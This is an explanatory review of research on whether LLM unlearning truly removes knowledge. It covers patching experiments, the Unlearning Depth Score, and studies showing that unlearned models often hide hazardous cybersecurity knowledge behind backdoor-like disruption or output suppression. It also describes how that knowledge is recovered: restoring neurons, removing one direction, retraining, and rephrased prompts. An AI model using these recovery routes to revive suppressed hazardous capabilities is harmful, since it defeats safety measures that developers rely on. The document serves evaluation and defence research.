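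Retraining a large model without the forget set usually costs too much, so researchers often work with invented facts. The TOFU benchmark has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on all of them and another copy, the retain model, on 90%, so they know exactly which facts the retain model never learned. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked two such models to name a geology author born in Karachi. The model trained on everything gave the right name, Hina Ameen, while the retain model answered "Anaya Jehangir". A perfectly unlearned model would also give a plausible wrong name, with no sign that it was avoiding the right one.

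### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provided early patching evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge in place. The paper separately tested the coefficient an MLP computes for each neuron and the fixed "value vector" which that coefficient multiplies. On a common view, the value vectors store facts and the coefficients determine which facts the model retrieves.

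Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to unlearn well-known concepts, ten for each model, with two standard methods. They then put one kind of component back to its original state, five neighboring layers at a time, and measured how far the model's output scores returned to those of the original:

*recovery = 1 − (error after restoration / error before restoration)*

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's scores over the next 30 tokens. If restoration reduces it from 4 to 1, recovery is 0.75.

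| What they restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | above 0.3 |
| MLP coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at best |

Restoring the value vectors achieved nothing because unlearning had hardly changed what they do. The unlearned model's own value vectors reproduced most of the original output once the original coefficients were restored. Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changed how the model retrieves the knowledge but left the stored knowledge intact.

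The result for the value vectors is solid, but the high recovery from the last layers is weaker evidence, because late coefficients contain much of the original model's answer, as the copied states did in the stitching experiments on RMU. The experiment also can't rule out that the model has lost some other part of the knowledge, such as the link between a question and the right coefficients. That loss would count as removal only if one defines a fact as the whole route from question to answer, rather than as the value vector alone.

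Changing retrieval also had side effects. With four unlearning methods, the more the models' answers about the target concepts changed, the more their answers to unrelated questions changed.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses the retain model to convert patching results into an Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). The score is 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if it is as absent as in a model that never had it.

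The method copies internal states from the retain model or the unlearned model into the original model, which learned the forget set. The researchers give the original a question followed by the correct answer and record the log-probability of each answer token. They then replace its residual stream at one layer with the other model's, but only at the positions from which the original predicts the answer. If the copied states lack the fact, the answer should become less likely.

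In stage 1, the states come from the retain model, and *D₁* is the average fall in log-probability. A large fall at some layer means the original model's state there contains something about the answer that the retain model's state lacks. The calculation excludes layers with a fall of 0.05 or less, since differences that small are mostly noise.

In stage 2, the states come from the unlearned model, and the fall is *D₂*. If unlearning removed the fact at that layer, *D₂* should be about as large as *D₁*. If the fact is still there, *D₂* should be near zero. Each layer gets a ratio:

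*layer ratio = D₂/D₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1*

The score for one fact is an average of these ratios in which a layer with a larger *D₁* counts for more:

*UDS = Σ(D₁ × layer ratio)/ΣD₁*

The score for the model is the average over all facts.

In an invented example with three layers, the question is where an author was born, and the original model gives the answer, "Seoul", a log-probability of −0.2.

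| Layer | With retain model's state | With unlearned model's state | *D₁* | *D₂* | Layer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 15 | −1.8 | −2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

At layer 15, *D₂/D₁* is 1.25, which the limit reduces to 1. The score is

*(0.4 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.40 + 1.6 × 1.00)/(0.4 + 1.0 + 1.6) = 2.1/3.0 = 0.70*

The score is higher than the plain average of the ratios, 0.55, because layer 15, where the unlearning looks complete, has the most weight. But the ratios for layers 5 and 10 suggest that the unlearned model still computes much of the answer and loses it later. Because each ratio is limited to 1, the score also doesn't show how much further the unlearned model has moved than the retain model at layer 15. Lee and colleagues therefore advise checking separately for damage to general abilities.

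### States that look empty but are not

Lee and colleagues compared UDS with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle-layer state to see which words it makes most likely. In one example, the answer was "historical fiction" and the developer had trained the model to prefer saying "I don't know". The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, while UDS gave 0.209.

At layer 13, the logit lens showed even less support for the answer in the unlearned model's state than in the retain model's. Yet copying that state into the original model lowered the answer's log-probability by only 0.299, compared with 1.299 for the retain model's state. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the states into a form that the output step can't decode but the original model's later layers could still use. No layers follow the last one, so both methods gave the same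 ratio there, 0.254.

### How well the score works

To validate the score, Lee and colleagues replaced the unlearned model with models that had never seen a known share of the forget set. These are the results for Llama models of three sizes:

| Share of forget set never seen | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
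| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores at the two ends of the scale are nearly guaranteed, because patching the original model's states into itself changes nothing, and the model that saw none of the forget set is also the stage 1 reference. The middle rows are more informative because they show that the score tracks how many facts a model lacks. But each of those facts was either in the training data or not, so these rows don't show that a half-erased fact would score 0.5.

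Lee and colleagues then compared UDS with 19 other measures on TOFU, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They first tested faithfulness, meaning how well a measure separates 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 that were not. UDS scored 0.971, which means it correctly ranks a randomly chosen model from each group about 97% of the time. The best measure based only on outputs scored 0.947, and the logit lens scored 0.927. A UDS of 0.77 separated the two groups best. Lee and colleagues propose it as the threshold for calling a model's knowledge erased, and the invented example would fall just short of it.

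The second test, of robustness, used 150 models unlearned with eight methods. One part compressed each model's weights to 4 bits and checked how much each measure changed; UDS scored 0.968. The other part retrained the models on the forget set for one pass and checked whether each measure changed by as much as it did for the retain model; UDS scored 0.900. The harmonic mean of these two scores, 0.932, was the highest of the 20 measures. The output measure that did best on faithfulness had a harmonic mean of 0.379.

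A developer who uses UDS and needs to know how easily the forgotten answers return still has to test for that separately. Lee and colleagues suggest that UDS could let developers skip separate tests with compressed or retrained models, but their results don't justify this. They report that one pass of retraining quickly brings back the models' ability to give the forgotten answers, while UDS stays almost the same. A stable score is still useful for comparing methods.

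When Lee and colleagues chose the best settings for each method by the usual measures, only two of the eight methods had a UDS above 0.77. One of these, UNDIAL, still behaved very differently from the retain model on tests designed to detect training data.

Training a model to answer "I don't know" left the most knowledge in place. In one such model, the average score was 0.076, with 0.025 for people's names and 0.624 for yes-or-no questions. Lee and colleagues think this is because "I don't know" works as a kind of denial of "yes". The position of the patch may be a simpler explanation. For a yes-or-no question, the patched position is the start of the answer, where the model learned to begin "I don't know". For a name, the text already includes "The author's full name is", so the model is past the point where it would normally decline to answer.

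The method can also work without a retain model, which is useful for hazardous knowledge because such a model seldom exists. Averaging *D₂* over all layers ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994). But this average has no reference value for complete removal, so it can only show whether one model has forgotten more than another.

### A receiving model that already knows the fact

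Kim and colleagues don't mention UDS, but they raise an objection to patching that applies to it. If the model that receives a copied state already encodes the fact, its later layers may complete the answer by themselves, so a correct answer doesn't show that the copied state contained the fact.

They solve this by copying the state into a model that never learned the fact. They fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B model on all of TOFU and another on the same data without 5% of the authors. Without patching, the second model predicted 61% of the tokens in the missing answers, presumably because much of an answer is ordinary phrasing. When the researchers replaced its state at the current token with the first model's, accuracy rose to 100%. The second model had never learned the missing facts, so they must have come from the copied state.

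How early the swap starts to work matters more than the 100%, because near the last layer the copied state is practically the answer. For each token, Kim and colleagues found the earliest layer from which every swap succeeds. They call the computation before this boundary "formation" and the rest "readout". The boundary varied widely between tokens, so no single layer is the right place to test or edit every fact.

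UDS always patches states into the original model, which contains every fact in the forget set. Each patch also leaves the original's own states for the question in place, and later layers can attend to them. The original might therefore restore an answer that the patched state lacks. Stage 1 partly controls for this. If the original could restore "Seoul" unaided after a patch at layer 10, it would also do so with the retain model's state. *D₁* would then be close to zero, and the layer would drop out of the score or count for very little.

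But the retain model's state and the unlearned model's state can differ in other ways. Suppose the retain model's state at layer 10 favors "Busan", a wrong guess, while the unlearned model's favors no city at all. The original model then has to override "Busan" in stage 1 but has no wrong answer to override in stage 2, so *D₂* could be much smaller than *D₁* even though neither state contains "Seoul". The unlearned state may also contain a trace of the fact that is too faint to produce the answer except in a model that already stores the fact. In both cases, UDS would be too low. It could also be too high if unlearning adds noise that disrupts the original model but leaves the fact in the state.

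An experimenter could check a low UDS by copying the unlearned model's states into the retain model. If the right answer appears well before the last layer, the unlearned model still computes it. If it doesn't appear, the fact may be gone, or the retain model may be unable to decode a state that unlearning has distorted. A low UDS and a failed swap would together suggest that something remains, but that a model may need to know the fact already to use it.

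Kim and colleagues use the boundary in their own unlearning method, also called TULIP. For each answer token, the method estimates the boundary with the logit lens and trains the state there to be at right angles to the vector that the output step associates with that token. This lowered accuracy on a set of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from 42.7% to 26.7%, close to guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. They take this as evidence that the method removes the knowledge. But the training directly reduces what the logit lens measures, and the "historical fiction" example shows that a state can carry the answer even when the logit lens doesn't detect it. Patching the states of a TULIP model into the original would be a stronger test.

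### How 23 unlearned models hide what they know

Hazardous knowledge is harder to study than invented authors because it comes from many sources in pretraining. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

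The study scored the same 1,987 four-choice questions in two ways, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). In the usual test, the model picks A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the other test, the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

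A version of the model that never trained on cybersecurity text might still rank some right answers first because of their wording, and without such a version it is hard to know how many. But random guessing would score about 25%, and these 14 models scored above 50%.

Shone and Dunlap describe two main ways the models hide answers. One resembles a backdoor, in that reading cybersecurity text triggers something that disrupts the model's internal computation. Most of the methods that looked best on the usual test hide answers this way. An earlier post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found the same in RMU, which fills the residual stream with "junk" when the subject is hazardous. Clearing the junk made the model coherent again and restored much, but not all, of the knowledge.

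The other way is to suppress the answer near the output. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR seemed to reach the right answer partway through their layers and then suppress it in the last few. Training had strengthened a group of neurons that are active on all text, usually by 3 to 50 times and in TAR by several hundred times. This fits a blocked output, one of the four explanations given at the start.

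Two experiments support this account. In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. As with Hong and colleagues' restorations, the restored neurons might have brought back part of the answer themselves.

The other experiment avoids that problem. In models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the internal state in one shared direction. Removing only this direction raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the answers must have come from the unlearned models themselves. This also casts doubt on whether the nine models outside the group of 14 lost the knowledge. A model that ranks the right answer first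 on 47% of questions would be outside that group but may still have most of the knowledge.

Behavioral studies also suggest that unlearning can hide knowledge rather than remove it. 凤凰网 describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first group. Accuracy on the tested facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that changed questions and strategic prompts can reveal information that standard tests suggest a model has forgotten.

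### Training a model not to hide

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent knowledge from being hidden during unlearning. They measured each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. The product is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely.

Suppose one neuron has an influence of +2 on an answer. Unlearning could reduce this to 0, or leave it at +2 and give another neuron an influence of −2. The total is 0 either way, but in the second case the answer returns if later training weakens the opposing neuron. Yang and colleagues call these opposing neurons "spurious unlearning neurons". With most of the standard methods they tested on Llama-3.2-3B, negative influence grew more than positive influence fell.

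Their method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the unlearning loss whenever a training step changes the influence of neurons that work against the answer:

*total loss = unlearning loss + λ × change in negative influence since the last step*

The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With this route closed, training has to reduce the support for the answer instead.

Yang and colleagues tested the result by retraining the unlearned models, either on a small part of the forget set or on ordinary instructions. The table gives accuracy afterwards on celebrity questions that the unlearned Llama models had all answered wrongly and that were not in the retraining data:

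| Unlearning method | Retrained on 10% of the forget set | Retrained on 30% | Retrained on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

SSIUU adds a penalty to gradient difference, so comparing those two rows shows the penalty's effect. The questions had three choices, so a model that simply guessed again would get about a third right. Scores of 50% or more are therefore clear evidence that knowledge came back, but guessing could explain all the results after training on ordinary instructions.

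The improvement was smaller on TOFU. After unlearning, the SSIUU model's answers had a word overlap of 17.8% with the correct answers. This rose to 31.8% after retraining on 10% of the forget set and to 37.5% after 30%, compared with 45.4% and 51.7% for gradient difference. Part of the rise may come from relearning the style of the answers, which a retain model would also do, but Yang and colleagues did not retrain one for comparison.

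They also used the logit lens to examine the SSIUU model's internal states. These no longer favored the wrong answer and scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. That fits real removal better than the 20% for gradient difference, but the logit lens can miss knowledge that later layers could still use. TOFU would allow a direct test, since one can train a retain model for it and compute the UDS of models unlearned with and without the penalty.
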